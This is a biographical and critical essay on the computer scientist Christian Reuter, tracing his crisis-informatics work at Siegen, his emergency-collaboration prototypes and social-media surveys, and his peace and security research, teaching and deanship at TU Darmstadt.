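# Christian Reuter: from crisis informatics at Siegen to the peace and security chair at TU Darmstadt

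## Studies, consulting and crisis informatics at Siegen, up to 2017

Christian Reuter is a German computer scientist who holds the chair of Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC) at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). He came to Darmstadt in 2017 from the University of Siegen, where he had studied, earned his first doctorate and built software with police officers and firefighters. He earned a second doctorate from Radboud University in the Netherlands in 2022.

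Most of the Siegen work belongs to crisis informatics, the study of how people, organisations, information and computing interact in emergencies, crises and disasters. Reuter and Kaufhold, in *Crisis Informatics*, credit the term to Hagar, who coined it in 2007. They trace the practice back to 2001, when citizens set up wikis to collect information about people missing after the attacks of 11 September. (Marc-André Kaufhold, a student of Reuter's at Siegen, later wrote his own thesis in the field.)

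Reuter took his methods from an older field, computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies how people work together and designs technology around their actual practices. Irene Greif and Paul Cashman coined the name for a 1984 workshop. CSCW researchers tend to distrust software that turns an official procedure into a fixed sequence of steps, because people keep departing from the procedure, often for good reasons, and especially in emergencies.

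### From consulting to research

According to TU Darmstadt's welcome notice *New at the Department* (2017), Reuter studied information systems, a subject between business and computing, at Siegen and at the École Supérieure de Commerce in Dijon, France. Before going into research, he worked as an IT consultant with companies such as the software maker SAP, the energy company RWE and Deutsche Telekom.

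The earliest publications listed in Reuter's doctoral thesis, *Emergent Collaboration Infrastructures* (2014), are a 2008 article about a web-based document system for an airline and 2009 papers with Volkmar Pipek on training people for crisis communication. From 2010 to 2014 he did his doctoral research at Siegen's Institute for Information Systems, until 2013 on a scholarship from the university's research school for business and economics. Over the same years he worked on InfoStrom, a project funded by the German research ministry on information technology for large power cuts, and in 2014 on EmerGent, a European Union project on social media in emergencies. He defended the thesis on 14 October 2014, with Pipek as first examiner and Volker Wulf as second, and received the top grade. Springer Gabler published it as a book in 2015.

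He then stayed on as a division manager at the institute and coordinated a graduate school called Sustainable Management Entrepreneurs. TU Darmstadt also names him as founding speaker of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) section on human-machine interaction in safety-critical systems, whose failure can endanger people. In 2014 he and six colleagues had already edited the proceedings of a workshop on human-computer interaction and social computing in crises.

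### The dissertation: what happens when the plan runs out

Emergency services have plans and software built to fit them. In a large incident, people who do not normally work together face tasks that no plan listed. Reuter calls the resulting cooperation emergent collaboration. It forms spontaneously in new and changing structures and cannot be fully planned in advance. He asked where such cooperation exposes the limits of existing tools, what new tools would help, how those tools might affect the organisations, and what designers should learn about method.

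The thesis collects seven articles that Reuter wrote with colleagues, including Benedikt Ley, Thomas Ludwig and Torben Wiedenhoefer. The fieldwork and prototypes were team efforts, and Reuter acknowledges that he and his colleagues carried out much of the research together.

The team used power cuts as the test case because almost everyone involved depends on electricity and no single service can handle a long outage alone. They worked in two districts of North Rhine-Westphalia. Siegen-Wittgenstein is hilly, wooded and fairly rural, and its firefighters are mostly volunteers. Rhein-Erft, west of Cologne, has large chemical and power plants and many professional fire departments.

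Researchers can rarely be present when a real crisis begins, so the team and its partners from the police, fire services and network operator wrote a windstorm scenario for each district and used it in the interviews. The Siegen-Wittgenstein version begins with a gale warning in January 2010. By Friday evening, callers are reporting fallen trees and flooded cellars, about 500 people are stuck on a train in a tunnel, a farm cannot milk its 200 or so cows, and the mobile networks have failed in the affected areas. Later that night, care homes are getting cold, and patients who depend on ventilators and dialysis need help.

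The researchers used the design case study, a method with three phases: studying a practice, building something for it and observing how people use it. For the first phase, they observed a control centre for a nine-hour working day, sat in on a crisis training and followed operations at a festival with about 400,000 visitors. They also held five group discussions of about four hours each and 22 interviews of one to two hours. In this first round, they talked to more than 50 people from district administration, police, fire services, the Red Cross and the network operator. Five interviews on mobile work followed in 2012.

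The team studied citizens through social media posts from three events: the 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland, the deadly crush at the Love Parade music festival in Duisburg the same year, and a 2011 tornado outbreak in the United States. The only other evidence about citizens in the first phase was what officials thought of them.

Most of the problems Reuter found arose between organisations. In one case a factory reported 19 injured, counting everyone who ought to see a doctor. The emergency services count only people who need care and transport to hospital, and by that definition there were two. The police operations software had no link to the control centre's system, so officers exported files as PDFs, e-mailed them and imported them again. The network operator e-mailed the fire service its list of blacked-out areas, and someone in the control centre drew the important ones onto the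 digital map by hand. A district fire chief complained of having to look in "40 windows" for things like wind speed and water levels.

Mobile phones helped bring in the right person quickly, but nobody else could hear the call, whereas everyone on a radio channel heard everything. Volunteers, who make up more than 80% of the membership of Germany's emergency organisations, were the worst equipped. In the volunteer fire departments that the team visited, their only IT was radios and their own smartphones.

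This account of practice is the best-supported part of the thesis because it is based on observation and on people describing what they already do, though the evidence comes from two districts in one German state.

### Four prototypes and their tests

The team built four connected tools. The base was SiRena, an invitation-only social network for emergency organisations, made with the open-source software Elgg. Profiles listed each member's organisation, rank and special skills, and members could form groups across organisations and share documents. SiRena opened in November 2011 to about 15 users and grew past 350 as they invited colleagues.

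That growth suggests some demand, though membership is weak evidence of use in a crisis. A volunteer fire chief welcomed the network in 2013 but wrote that its full use would become clear only with time. A police manager saw little need for it inside the force, which already had such a system, but saw more value in using it for contact with other services.

The second tool, ISAC, was a shared map for assessing a situation. Users could overlay weather data, hospitals or blackout areas on Google Maps, draw road blocks and save different maps for different kinds of emergency. In 2011, twelve people from the police, the fire services and the network operator tried an early version at their workplaces, thinking aloud as they worked through set tasks. They could prepare a map and pass it on, but they found this of little use in a crisis and wanted to look at the same map at the same time. The team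 added a live mode that shows invited users every change as it happens.

In 2013, 16 users could use the new version freely for three to five weeks and were then interviewed. Few used it in real work. Some control centres had browsers too old to run it, and one police station still had Internet Explorer 6, from 2001. A separate computer across the room was no help during an operation. Others already had their own map system and saw no reason to copy data into a trial that might soon end.

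In one exception, when a fire disabled a major telecommunications operator's distribution centre, the fire service used ISAC to mark the exclusion zone and the places where it had taken people after the evacuation. Users judged the tool too slow for immediate danger but well suited to floods and other events that last for days. They had almost no objection to sharing information with other services, except for police tactics.

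MoCo, the third tool, put the shared map on Android phones and tablets. The person who started a session invited others, who could be at the scene, at home or in another organisation, and only one participant at a time could write on the map. MoRep, also for Android, reversed the usual direction of reporting. The control centre chose a unit by role or location and specified what it needed, such as a photograph of a certain spot. The unit then answered on a form.

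Security rules, privacy and worries about documentation kept both phone apps out of live operations. Instead, eleven police and fire service members, all from Siegen-Wittgenstein, explored them in guided sessions of about 45 minutes. A fire chief who had tested the shared map said it could bring in people "that were previously left out", which the thesis treats as MoCo's main benefit. Participants thought MoRep would help local volunteers who don't know what information the control centre needs, and trained officers newly posted to an unfamiliar area. Some doubted that units at the scene would bother with a preset form.

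All these tests produced opinions about use, but no figures on whether decisions became faster or better. Reuter accordingly writes only of "potential organizational effects". He also names two gaps. The team evaluated the applications only with emergency organisations, not with citizens or spontaneous volunteers. The tools also need communication networks that a crisis can take down, which is an awkward limitation in a thesis about power cuts.

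On method, he argues more generally that when a tool fails, designers should look past the single fault and ask what separates the people trying to work together, such as place, working hours, organisation, vocabulary or hardware. Each such distance marks an edge of what he calls the collaboration sphere, the range of cooperation that users know their tools support. The old browsers were one of these edges, and by his own account ISAC failed to overcome it. He does not want designers to remove every edge, because a tool designed for all conditions would suit each one less well.

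### Who talks to whom: the four-way scheme

The most widely used part of the dissertation is a simple grid, which Reuter first published in 2012 with Alexandra Marx and Pipek. It sorts crisis communication by whether the sender and recipient are authorities or citizens, which gives four flows: authorities to citizens, citizens to citizens, citizens to authorities, and authorities to authorities. Reuter notes that the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli had drawn up a similar list of five flows in 1988. The grid added a way to classify the new uses of social media.

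Two of the three social media cases were the volcanic ash crisis of April 2010 and the Love Parade disaster, in which 21 people died. During the ash crisis, airlines mostly used Twitter and Facebook to broadcast information, while stranded passengers expected replies. Over the same week, Lufthansa posted 69 tweets and replied to about 17 customers, while Air Berlin posted 18 and answered three questions. At the Love Parade, a few visitors warned of overcrowding beforehand, but the team found only three photographs on Flickr that had been uploaded before the disaster. Most material was posted afterwards, too late to warn anyone, though it could still help investigators.

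The windstorm blackout shows how the four flows differ in practice.

- Authorities to citizens: the district and the network operator announce which areas are without power and for how long. Reuter suggests letting people set a trigger in advance, for instance an outage expected to last more than four hours, so that a message reaches them automatically. Someone with a ventilator at home could then act early, and fewer people would ring the hotline.
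- Citizens to citizens: neighbours pool what they have and need. Who owns a generator? Where is there a well that works without the mains? Who needs dialysis? This works only if people have collected some of the answers beforehand.
- Citizens to authorities: in the scenario the farmers, the rail passengers and the care homes all contact the control centre. A photograph from a blocked street could tell the dispatcher more than a call, provided somebody has time to look at it and reason to trust it.
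- Authorities to authorities: the operator's list of dead areas has to reach the fire service, which can then see which care homes lie inside them. This is where staff were redrawing e-mailed lists by hand, and it is the job for which the team designed ISAC.

Floods provide real examples of two of the flows. Reuter and Kaufhold report that citizens helped to build dykes and distribute goods during the European floods of 2013. During a flood in Saxony in 2010, a regional television channel asked viewers for pictures and received more than 1,000, while a search of Flickr, where nobody had asked for any, returned one page of results. Reuter concluded that citizens provide more when someone invites them to contribute and gives them one place to send material. That is plausible, but it is only one comparison, and a television channel has an audience that a fire service lacks.

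The grid is a classification scheme and cannot be used to make predictions. Some actors also fit it poorly. Airlines and network operators count as authorities although they are companies, and the news media, which mattered in Duisburg and in Saxony, have no cell of their own. When the phone networks fail, as they do by eight in the evening in the scenario, every flow that depends on them stops.

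### Volunteers, and a review of fifteen years

After his doctorate, Reuter's research focused more on citizens. The University of Siegen's *KOKOS* page lists him as one of three contacts for the project, which ran from May 2015 to April 2018 with 1.8 million euros from the research ministry. The project aimed to make the public an active partner in crisis management. The planners had in mind food banks, whose staff know how to distribute supplies, and sports teams, whose members are used to working together and could help clear up.

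Some of the project's publications addressed gaps in the thesis. City-Share is a public display on which affected people post needs and volunteers post offers. The team first studied how 18 people involved in disaster management worked, then tested the display with several users. Social Offline Map, an app from 2017, addressed the network problem by passing social media content directly between smartphones when the usual infrastructure is down.

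The project's list also includes "Fifteen Years of Social Media in Emergencies", a review by Reuter and Kaufhold published in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 2018. It covers research since the attacks of 2001, much of it on single events. Its main conclusion is that patterns recur across crises in how people use social media, the roles they take on, and how citizens and authorities regard it.

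Reuter and Kaufhold updated the review in a later handbook chapter. They use the four flows as the patterns of use and sort roles into a second grid, which separates the public from the authorities and work at the scene from work online. Studies they cite suggest that citizens in a crisis mostly act rationally and seldom panic, though volunteers who organise online can also spread outdated or false information. Research on emergency managers in the United States found too few trained staff, missing guidelines, doubts about trustworthiness and more information than anyone could process.

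The chapter passes quickly over communication among authorities, because it does not directly involve citizens. That had been the main subject of the dissertation.

In 2018 Reuter also published an edited German textbook, *Sicherheitskritische Mensch-Computer-Interaktion* ("Safety-Critical Human-Computer Interaction"). He had earlier helped set up the Informatics Society's section on the same subject.

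## The Darmstadt chair and a second doctorate, 2017 to 2022

In autumn 2017, Reuter became a full professor in TU Darmstadt's Department of Computer Science and head of the new PEASEC research group. TU Darmstadt announced that he planned to work closely with the Department of History and Social Sciences on its degree in International Studies/Peace and Conflict Studies. By 2020 he was also a secondary member of that department, according to *Informatik für den Frieden* (2020), an interview in the university's research magazine, hoch3FORSCHEN.

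TU Darmstadt already had IANUS, an interdisciplinary working group on science, technology and peace, and Reuter named it as one of his reasons for looking forward to the job. The chair added a permanent professorship with its own staff and teaching. Some of the research he announced continued his work at Siegen, such as social media in crises and the vulnerability of mobile networks, energy and food supply. He also announced research on cross-border conflicts and digital counter-terrorism, which went beyond the storms, floods and power cuts he had studied before.

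### Technical peace research, and why Germany has so few chairs in it

Technical peace research applies natural science, engineering and computer science to questions of war, arms control and peace. A physicist in the field might work on krypton-85, a noble gas that escapes when a plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Measuring the gas in the air can reveal an undeclared plant. Political scientists can explain why a government would hide such a plant, but they need technical researchers to detect it.

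Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020), in *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, trace the field to the late 1940s and the spread of nuclear weapons. They regard the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who set up a research unit on global questions, as its founder in Germany. Small groups formed in Bochum, Darmstadt, Hamburg and Kiel in the 1980s, but the field had no endowed professorship until 2006, when one was created in Hamburg. In 2020 Hamburg and Darmstadt were the only German universities with professorships in the field, apart from a junior professorship in Aachen.

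They explain this mostly by how universities work. The field is too small to generate new posts by itself. It also spans several faculties, so when a chair falls vacant, no department has much reason to give it up for peace research. Research institutes outside the universities don't fill the gap, because they tend to specialise in either natural or social science.

The German Council of Science and Humanities (Wissenschaftsrat), the country's main advisory body on science policy, had already called for change in its recommendations for peace and conflict research, *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2019). It judged the field's political and social science core to be in very good shape but the technical side to be precarious, although Germany had once led the world in it. The council urged the federal and state governments to build up the technical side.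 In *Fachgespräch zur Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, a presentation for the council in Munich, Ursula Münch (2019) specified senior and training posts at two or more sites. The council also asked Germany's new cybersecurity institutes to take up questions of peace and conflict.

In its account of the council's findings in Hesse, Goethe University Frankfurt said the computer science professorship at Darmstadt still had room to grow. Reuter and his three co-authors strongly endorsed the call for more posts. All four work in the field and could expect to benefit, but the council had no such stake, and the number of professorships is easy to check.

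### Why computer scientists should study war

Reuter made the case to a general audience in TU Darmstadt's *Computer science for peace* (2020), the English version of the magazine interview by the science journalist Jutta Witte. He said that scientists in the 1950s and 1960s thought about how to use nuclear power for energy but not for weapons. He sees new work of this kind in cyberspace, where harmful activity between states has become normal and many countries are building up cyber forces.

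A cyberweapon, as Reuter describes it, is usually a security hole in software or hardware together with code that exploits it. A military that wants to use the hole has a reason not to tell the manufacturer, so the hole stays open in everyone else's systems too. The target could be a missile base or an energy supply system. An enemy might therefore deliberately cause power cuts, which were the test case in his Siegen dissertation.

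Attackers are also hard to identify. Satellite images show a missile launch, but nobody had fully traced the December 2017 attack on the German government's network nearly three years later. Investigators often can't tell whether an intrusion is crime, espionage or an attempt to provoke a conflict between states. The difference matters because a state can prosecute a spy without going to war.

These technical problems have political consequences, which is a strong argument for involving computer scientists. Reuter's advice to programmers is harder to follow. He wants them to accept that their work can do damage and to decide during development which uses to rule out, for instance by providing some modules only in encrypted form. But he also says that dual use, the potential of a technology to serve both civilian and military ends, is such a challenge in computing because people can fairly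 easily change software and adapt it to purposes its makers never had in mind. If so, careful design can make misuse more difficult but will seldom prevent it.

Reuter calls the resulting subject IT peace research. Part of it is empirical research on the role information technology plays in conflicts. The other part is building things that might keep a conflict in cyberspace from escalating, or limit the damage.

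### The three strands of PEASEC

PEASEC works where cybersecurity and privacy, peace and conflict research, and human-computer interaction overlap.

- Cybersecurity and privacy: analysing public posts can help in a crisis, but it can also help someone follow a particular person. In 2020 the group was working on software for analysing social media data that would curb such tracking from the outset.
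- Peace and conflict research: how could states limit cyberweapons? Inspectors need something to inspect, and Reuter and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on which technical properties of a cyberweapon they should monitor. Code is also easy to copy and pass from one country to another.
- Human-computer interaction: the group built Trusty Tweet, a browser plug-in that shows readers signs that a post may be fake news.

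Reuter told Witte that his team always starts from a deficit in society, studies it through empirical social research and only then looks for a technical remedy. This approach is close to the design case study he used with firefighters and police officers in Siegen. He admits that it creates extra work, because the researchers need to understand each other's fields and still win recognition in their own.

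### A textbook for two kinds of student

Teaching had a similar problem. There were plenty of textbooks on peace research and on the branches of computer science, but very few that combined the two. Reuter edited *Information Technology for Peace and Security* to fill the gap. Springer Vieweg published the first edition in 2019 and a revised and expanded second edition in 2024.

The book starts with basic ideas such as war, conflict and the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. It then covers cyber conflict, arms control, the difficulty of attributing attacks, and critical infrastructure. The second edition has 22 chapters by 31 authors from 14 universities and research institutes (PEASEC, 2024). It discusses Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war between Israel and Hamas from 2023, and now has a separate part on artificial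 intelligence. Reuter wrote or co-wrote half of the chapters, so much of the book reflects his own group's view of the field.

In March 2020, Marion Birch reviewed the first edition of Reuter's *Information Technology for Peace and Security* in *Medicine, Conflict and Survival*. Birch recommended it as a textbook and also to people who are not studying IT.

The book is the basis of a course that PEASEC has taught since the winter of 2018/19. *Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe et al., 2024) describes a lecture with 50 to 150 students. Some study computer science, IT security or information systems, and others are on the peace and conflict degree that TU Darmstadt runs with Goethe University Frankfurt. The exercises involve no programming. In one, students explain the militarisation of cyberspace with a real example. In another, they compare two ways of protecting a network, the "walled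 fortress" and "defence in depth", and relate each to resilience.

Students often pick the questions closest to their own subject and then act as experts for the rest of the class. Peace research students are used to reading a text before class, but this is new to many computer science students. Computer science students have often said that this was their first course without a "right or wrong". Some of them wanted more technology, while a peace research student asked for "less cyber".

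Over the first four winters, students gave the lecture average grades between 1.67 and 1.89 on the German scale, where 1 is best. That is a good result for a course with such a mixed audience, though the people who reported the grades also taught the course. The grades measure satisfaction, not how much the computer scientists learned about politics or the peace researchers about networks.

### The Radboud dissertation

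Five years into the Darmstadt job, Reuter defended a second dissertation, *A European Perspective on Crisis Informatics*, at Radboud University in Nijmegen. According to PEASEC's calendar, the defense took place on 11 October 2022. Springer published the thesis as a 281-page book the following month.

Reuter was already a full professor and didn't need a second doctorate for the post. He probably wanted it for its subject. His Siegen doctorate was in information systems, and the new one, in the politics of safety and security, gave him a formal qualification on the social science side of his chair. It was also feasible because the thesis builds on articles he had written with colleagues, including a survey for the EmerGent project.

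At Siegen he had asked what emergency organisations needed in order to work together. In Reuter (2022), *A European Perspective on Crisis Informatics*, he asks what citizens and emergency services in Europe think of social media in an emergency, and what citizens expect the services to do with it. Almost 10,000 people took part across the sub-studies. The main surveys were these:

- Emergency service staff in Europe, in 2014 and again in 2017.
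- Citizens in 30 European countries. Reuter and Spielhofer (2017), in *Towards Social Resilience*, surveyed 1,034 people for EmerGent.
- Citizens in Germany, the UK, the Netherlands and Italy, in 2016 and 2017. ATHENE's *Study on Risk Cultures and Social Media Use in Emergencies*, a news item from Germany's National Research Center for Applied Cybersecurity, puts the number at more than 7,000.

The four-country surveys are the main evidence. The EmerGent sample averages about 34 people per country, too few to compare countries. The four national samples were representative, meaning the researchers chose them to mirror the population. Reuter, Kaufhold and colleagues (2017), who reported the German results in *Social Media in Emergencies*, knew of no earlier representative study of citizens' views on the subject.

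Reuter found that emergency staff's use of social media rose between 2014 and 2017, and that their private use strongly influences their views on using it at work. A fire chief's opinion of social media may therefore reflect the chief's private use as much as its usefulness at a fire.

### Risk culture and the one-hour reply

*The Impact of Risk Cultures* (Reuter, Kaufhold and colleagues, 2019) compares social media use in emergencies in Britain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Across the four countries, 45% of respondents had used social media during an emergency. Use was comparatively frequent among the Dutch and Italians and moderate among Germans, while the British had relatively little interest in using it in future. People in all four countries named the same advantages and barriers.

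To explain the differences, they turned to risk culture, a society's shared expectations about who is responsible for preventing and coping with crises. People in Germany look first to the state, while people in the Netherlands see the individual as mainly responsible. It makes sense that people who expect to cope alone would look for information online, while those who expect the state to act would wait for an official announcement.

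The 2019 article suggests only that risk cultures "may account for" the pattern. This caution is justified because, with four countries, almost any other difference between them could produce the same ranking, such as which apps people already use or how recently they have lived through a disaster. The finding is still useful to emergency services, which can't assume that a social media strategy from a neighbouring country will meet the expectations of their own public.

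Those expectations are high. *Increasing adoption despite perceived limitations of social media in emergencies* (Reuter, Kaufhold and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2015 international survey beside older results. In the 2015 survey, 69% of respondents expected emergency services to monitor their own social media pages regularly, and 41% expected a response within an hour if they asked for help there. An American Red Cross survey in 2012 had found that 36% expected help within an hour.

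Few services could promise that, least of all poorly equipped volunteer fire departments like those around Siegen. Somebody would have to read the messages around the clock, including during a storm, when the most messages arrive and the staff are busiest.

Two chapters of the dissertation deal with tools. One describes software that lets emergency staff set their own criteria for judging the quality of social media posts, so they don't have to read every post. The other presents XHELP, an application for volunteers who organise help across several social networks at once.

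### How far to trust the numbers

All the survey figures are self-reported. Respondents had to remember what they did in an emergency or guess what they would expect in one. The 41% figure reflects an expected response time to a posted call for help, not a measured one.

Later German surveys give some idea of how much such answers can move. The 2023 article compares representative samples from three years:

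| Share of German respondents | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use social media at all | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Have used it in an emergency | 54% | 89% | 70% |
| Expect emergency services to monitor it continuously | no figure | 58% | 62% |
| See false rumours as a drawback | no figure | 54% | 76% |

Reuter and colleagues correctly conclude that use in emergencies was higher in 2019 and 2021 than in 2017. But a rise of 35 points in two years, followed by a fall of 19, is strange for a question about past experience, and the fall came during a pandemic, when one would expect a rise. The 54% for 2017 is also hard to reconcile with the four-country study, where German use was only moderate and the overall figure was 45%. Differences in the samples or in how people understood the question probably explain some of these changes. The growing worry about false rumours is easier to believe,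 since so much misleading information about COVID-19 circulated between the surveys.

The results also depend on how the survey defines social media and emergencies. In 2021, a survey for Germany's public broadcasters found that 59% of people over 14 used social media, compared with 98% in Reuter and colleagues' survey. Reuter and colleagues count messaging services, and WhatsApp was the service their respondents used most in emergencies, at 57%. They also define an emergency broadly enough to include a burglary, so someone who messaged a relative on WhatsApp after a break-in would count as using social media in an emergency, as would someone who organised sandbags on Facebook during a flood.

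## Research centres, the deanship and honours at Darmstadt

PEASEC belongs to three large research centres, each shared by many professors: emergenCITY, which studies cities in crises, ATHENE, which works on applied cybersecurity, and CROSSING, which works on cryptography. Reuter leads a part of each. A German professorship pays for only a few permanent posts. Most of the researchers around it work on grants that last a few years, and part of that money comes through centres like these.

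### emergenCITY

According to TU Darmstadt's *emergenCITY* page, the government of Hesse decided in 2019 to set up the centre, and work started in January 2020 with 23 professors from subjects including electrical engineering, law and history. LOEWE, the state's research funding programme, funds the centre from 2020 to 2026. emergenCITY's *About Us* page lists the universities of Kassel and Marburg as partners. The City of Darmstadt, the German Aerospace Center and the federal civil protection office are also involved.

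The centre starts from the fact that cities now run their energy, transport, health care and administration on digital systems, so a storm, a technical fault or an attack can disable several of them at once. One of its responses is the "advertising pillar 4.0", which emergenCITY's *Strengthening Digital Resilience* describes as a warning display with its own energy supply. It fits onto an ordinary advertising pillar and shows residents information and instructions during a long power cut. Researchers first used it in public during Darmstadt's siren test in June 2025. Reuter's Siegen prototypes lacked this kind of tool and depended on networks that a blackout can take down.

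Reuter has been a principal investigator at emergenCITY since the centre opened, in the programme areas "Information" and "City and Society". On 1 October 2024 he joined the board and took over "Information", which he coordinates with Kaufhold and Markus Henkel, a doctoral student. On 28 April 2025 the board accepted him as a deputy coordinator to succeed Max Mühlhäuser. emergenCITY's *Christian Reuter Appointed Deputy Coordinator* lists two other deputies, Michèle Knodt and Anja Klein, under the coordinator Matthias Hollick.

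PEASEC contributes research on digital warning systems and on how people organise themselves online in a crisis. For example, Steffen Haesler of PEASEC developed the app PairSonic with Hollick and Florentin Putz. Neighbours who meet after a disaster can use it to exchange contact details and stay in touch securely, without giving an attacker the chance to slip in false details. Older systems make users do tedious checks, whereas PairSonic does the checks automatically by sending sound between phones. In a laboratory study with 45 people, summarised by PEASEC (2024), participants clearly preferred PairSonic to SafeSlinger, the best existing system. But some felt less secure with PairSonic because they associated security with complexity.

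emergenCITY (2026) reported in September that the centre's final funding phase was ending, and its researchers had held their last annual meeting in May. A separate transfer centre, Digital Resilience Xchange, has been putting emergenCITY's results into practice since September 2025. In September 2026, Reuter and Florian Müller discussed the vulnerability of digital infrastructure at a parliamentary breakfast in Berlin.

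### ATHENE

The federal research ministry and the state of Hesse fund ATHENE. Reuter and Andreas Heinemann coordinate its research field *User-centered Security and Privacy (UCSP)*. Reuter's work for the centre goes back to at least 2022, when ATHENE listed one of his articles among its publications.

The field deals with a weakness in European data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over their data, but many can't make much use of them. ATHENE's researchers argue that people need the legal and technical means to act, enough knowledge to see what their choices would lead to, and ways of acting that don't take too much time or money. A privacy setting that takes an hour to find, for example, doesn't meet the last requirement.

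PEASEC takes part in several of the field's projects. AIDA involves citizens in finding deceptive designs, which are screens that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. XR-GUARD aims to find ways to detect manipulated perception in extended reality, which includes virtual reality headsets. PIONEER is developing a "privacy companion" to motivate and inform users, and PriVis uses visualisation to give people more control over their privacy online. In March 2026 emergenCITY reported that Kaufhold had a coordinating role in CYNTRA, an ATHENE project that uses AI against online hate speech.

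A study from PriVis shows how hard it is to tell what makes people trust software. Enno Steinbrink and Reuter compared two German COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. The developers of the Corona-Warn-App published its source code early on, while the makers of the Luca app at first did not. Steinbrink and Reuter used a regression to estimate which factors were associated with using the Corona-Warn-App, Luca or both.

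Trust in the publisher and the government mattered for app use. People who said they understood the term "open-source software" were also more likely to use the Corona-Warn-App, alone or with Luca, but no more likely to use Luca alone. Open code may build trust among people who know what it means, but it is equally possible that these people are more interested in technology and would have installed the official app anyway.

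*A quarter century of usable security and privacy research* (Reuter, Lo Iacono and Benlian, 2022), an overview of the field, explains why PEASEC keeps returning to differences between users. Research on usable security began in the mid-1990s with passwords and e-mail. It has since produced many tools to help people behave more safely, but many of them work less well than their designers hoped. Reuter and his co-authors call for more transparency and for tools that adapt to the user.

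In 2024, Kilian Demuth, Reuter and three colleagues grouped users into what they call support personas, based on how much users know and worry about privacy. They built a browser extension against script tracking, in which websites run code that records what visitors do, and gave each persona a different interface. The interfaces worked as intended with 31 participants. This is an encouraging first result, but such a small trial can't show whether people would keep using the extension.

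### CROSSING and the case for transparency

The same study also counted towards CROSSING, Collaborative Research Centre 1119 at TU Darmstadt. Its full name is "Cryptography-Based Security Solutions: Enabling Trust in New and Next Generation Computing Environments", and the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds it. The DFG project database names Reuter as head of two current projects there:

- "Transparency as User-Centered Intervention for Privacy and Security", which began in 2022. On CROSSING's own website the cryptographer Thomas Schneider appears beside him as a principal investigator.
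- "Integrated Research Training Group", the centre's programme for its doctoral researchers.

The database also lists him as a participating researcher in "Privacy and Trust for Mobile Users", a DFG research training group that has since ended.

The first project, *Transparency as User-Centered Intervention for Privacy and Security*, is meant to find out when, and for which users, understandable indicators lead to better decisions about security and privacy, according to its DFG entry. Even when a cryptographic mechanism is sound in theory, its users may be unable to tell whether it is working. According to CROSSING's page on the project, security mechanisms that ignore what users need may work less well, and so make a system less secure.

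Sebastian Linsner, Demuth, Reuter and two colleagues tested the idea on smart speakers. A smart speaker has a microphone and runs software that its owner can't inspect. Remote attestation checks that nobody has changed that software. A second device requests evidence about the code the speaker is running and compares the response with what an unmodified speaker would send. The owner can't tell whether this check took place or an attacker faked the result.

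The researchers therefore built a phone app that checks the speaker over an audio channel, so the owner can hear which device the phone is testing and follow the process. They tested two versions with 35 participants, one with explanations of the technical steps and one without. Participants trusted the check more and understood it better with the explanations.

This supports the project's basic idea, but trust is a risky measure because the project aims at better decisions, and more trust helps only if the speaker deserves it. A fraudulent app could offer equally good explanations. A harder test would include speakers that someone had tampered with and check whether the explanations helped people spot them. The PairSonic result raises a related problem, because a design that reduced users' work made some of them feel less safe. Both studies suggest that people judge security partly by what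 they can see of it. Developers therefore have a reason to show the process, though attackers also have a reason to imitate it.

### Four years in the dean's office

Reuter took on much of this while also helping to run the Department of Computer Science. He was vice-dean under Felix Wolf from 1 April 2021 to 31 March 2023, and dean from 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2025. The department council elected his vice-dean, Carsten Binnig, to succeed him, and TU Darmstadt (2025) announced the handover for 1 April.

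The figures for this period come from Reuter's own closing statement, PEASEC's *Leadership Transition at TU Darmstadt’s Department of Computer Science*. The department started with 22 regular professorships and filled 12 new ones, with six more appointments close or in progress. Its research groups grew from 350 to 400 people. New degree programmes took student numbers past 4,000, making the department the largest at the university.

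It was clearly a time of fast growth, but the figures are imprecise. The statement describes growth "in two years" but also covers events from 2022, when Reuter was still vice-dean, so the starting point could be 2021 or 2023. The 12 appointments also may not have raised the number of professors from 22 to 34, because some colleagues may have left in the meantime.

Credit for the professorships also belongs to more than one dean, since the posts need money from the university or the state, and the search for a professor can easily outlast a dean's two-year term. Reuter writes that "the success is the result of a collective effort" and that the dean's office supported and facilitated it. The organisational changes are easier to attribute to the office. The department revised its rules for doctorates, awarded its 1,000th doctorate in 2023, and began holding colloquia every summer and winter,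 at which 15 new colleagues introduced their research groups.

In 2024, during Reuter's term as dean, PEASEC introduced a course called Computer Science and Society. It is compulsory for all bachelor's students of computer science, so it will reach many who would never have chosen the group's lecture on peace and security.

Shortly after leaving the dean's office, Reuter became deputy coordinator of emergenCITY. In 2025 the German Informatics Society appointed him as its ambassador at TU Darmstadt, a post in which he succeeded Dieter Fellner. According to PEASEC's *Professor Christian Reuter Appointed GI Ambassador (GI-Botschafter, ehem. GI-Vertrauensdozent) for TU Darmstadt*, ambassadors are the society's local contacts, who organise events and tell students about its competitions, workshops and funding.

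### Prizes, and who won them

The fullest record of Reuter's honours is the awards list of his own group, PEASEC. The personal prizes on it all date from 2015, the year after his first doctorate:

- The Rolf H. Brunswig doctoral prize, for the best dissertation in the University of Siegen's faculty of economics, information systems and business law. The prize still exists, and University of Siegen's *Research prizes* page puts its value in 2025 at 2,500 euros.
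- An honourable mention in the German Informatics Society's dissertation prize for CSCW. Matthias Heinrich of TU Chemnitz won the prize itself.
- The prize of the Siegen Chamber of Industry and Commerce for outstanding applied research, which went to three people that year.

Siegen also nominated the dissertation for the Informatics Society's general dissertation prize. PEASEC's list includes a grant that the federal research ministry gave to Reuter's young research group in Siegen for KontiKat, a project that studied how citizens and companies could support each other in disasters.

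Reuter's awards at Darmstadt are for co-authored papers. In 2020 Jasmin Haunschild, Kaufhold and Reuter won the social impact award at the International Conference on Wirtschaftsinformatik, the main information systems conference in the German-speaking countries. In 2023 the smart speaker study and a more technical paper on the same method won the CROSSING Collaboration Award, which PEASEC shared with a group at the University of Duisburg-Essen. This award carries less weight as outside recognition because it comes from a centre to which Reuter belongs.

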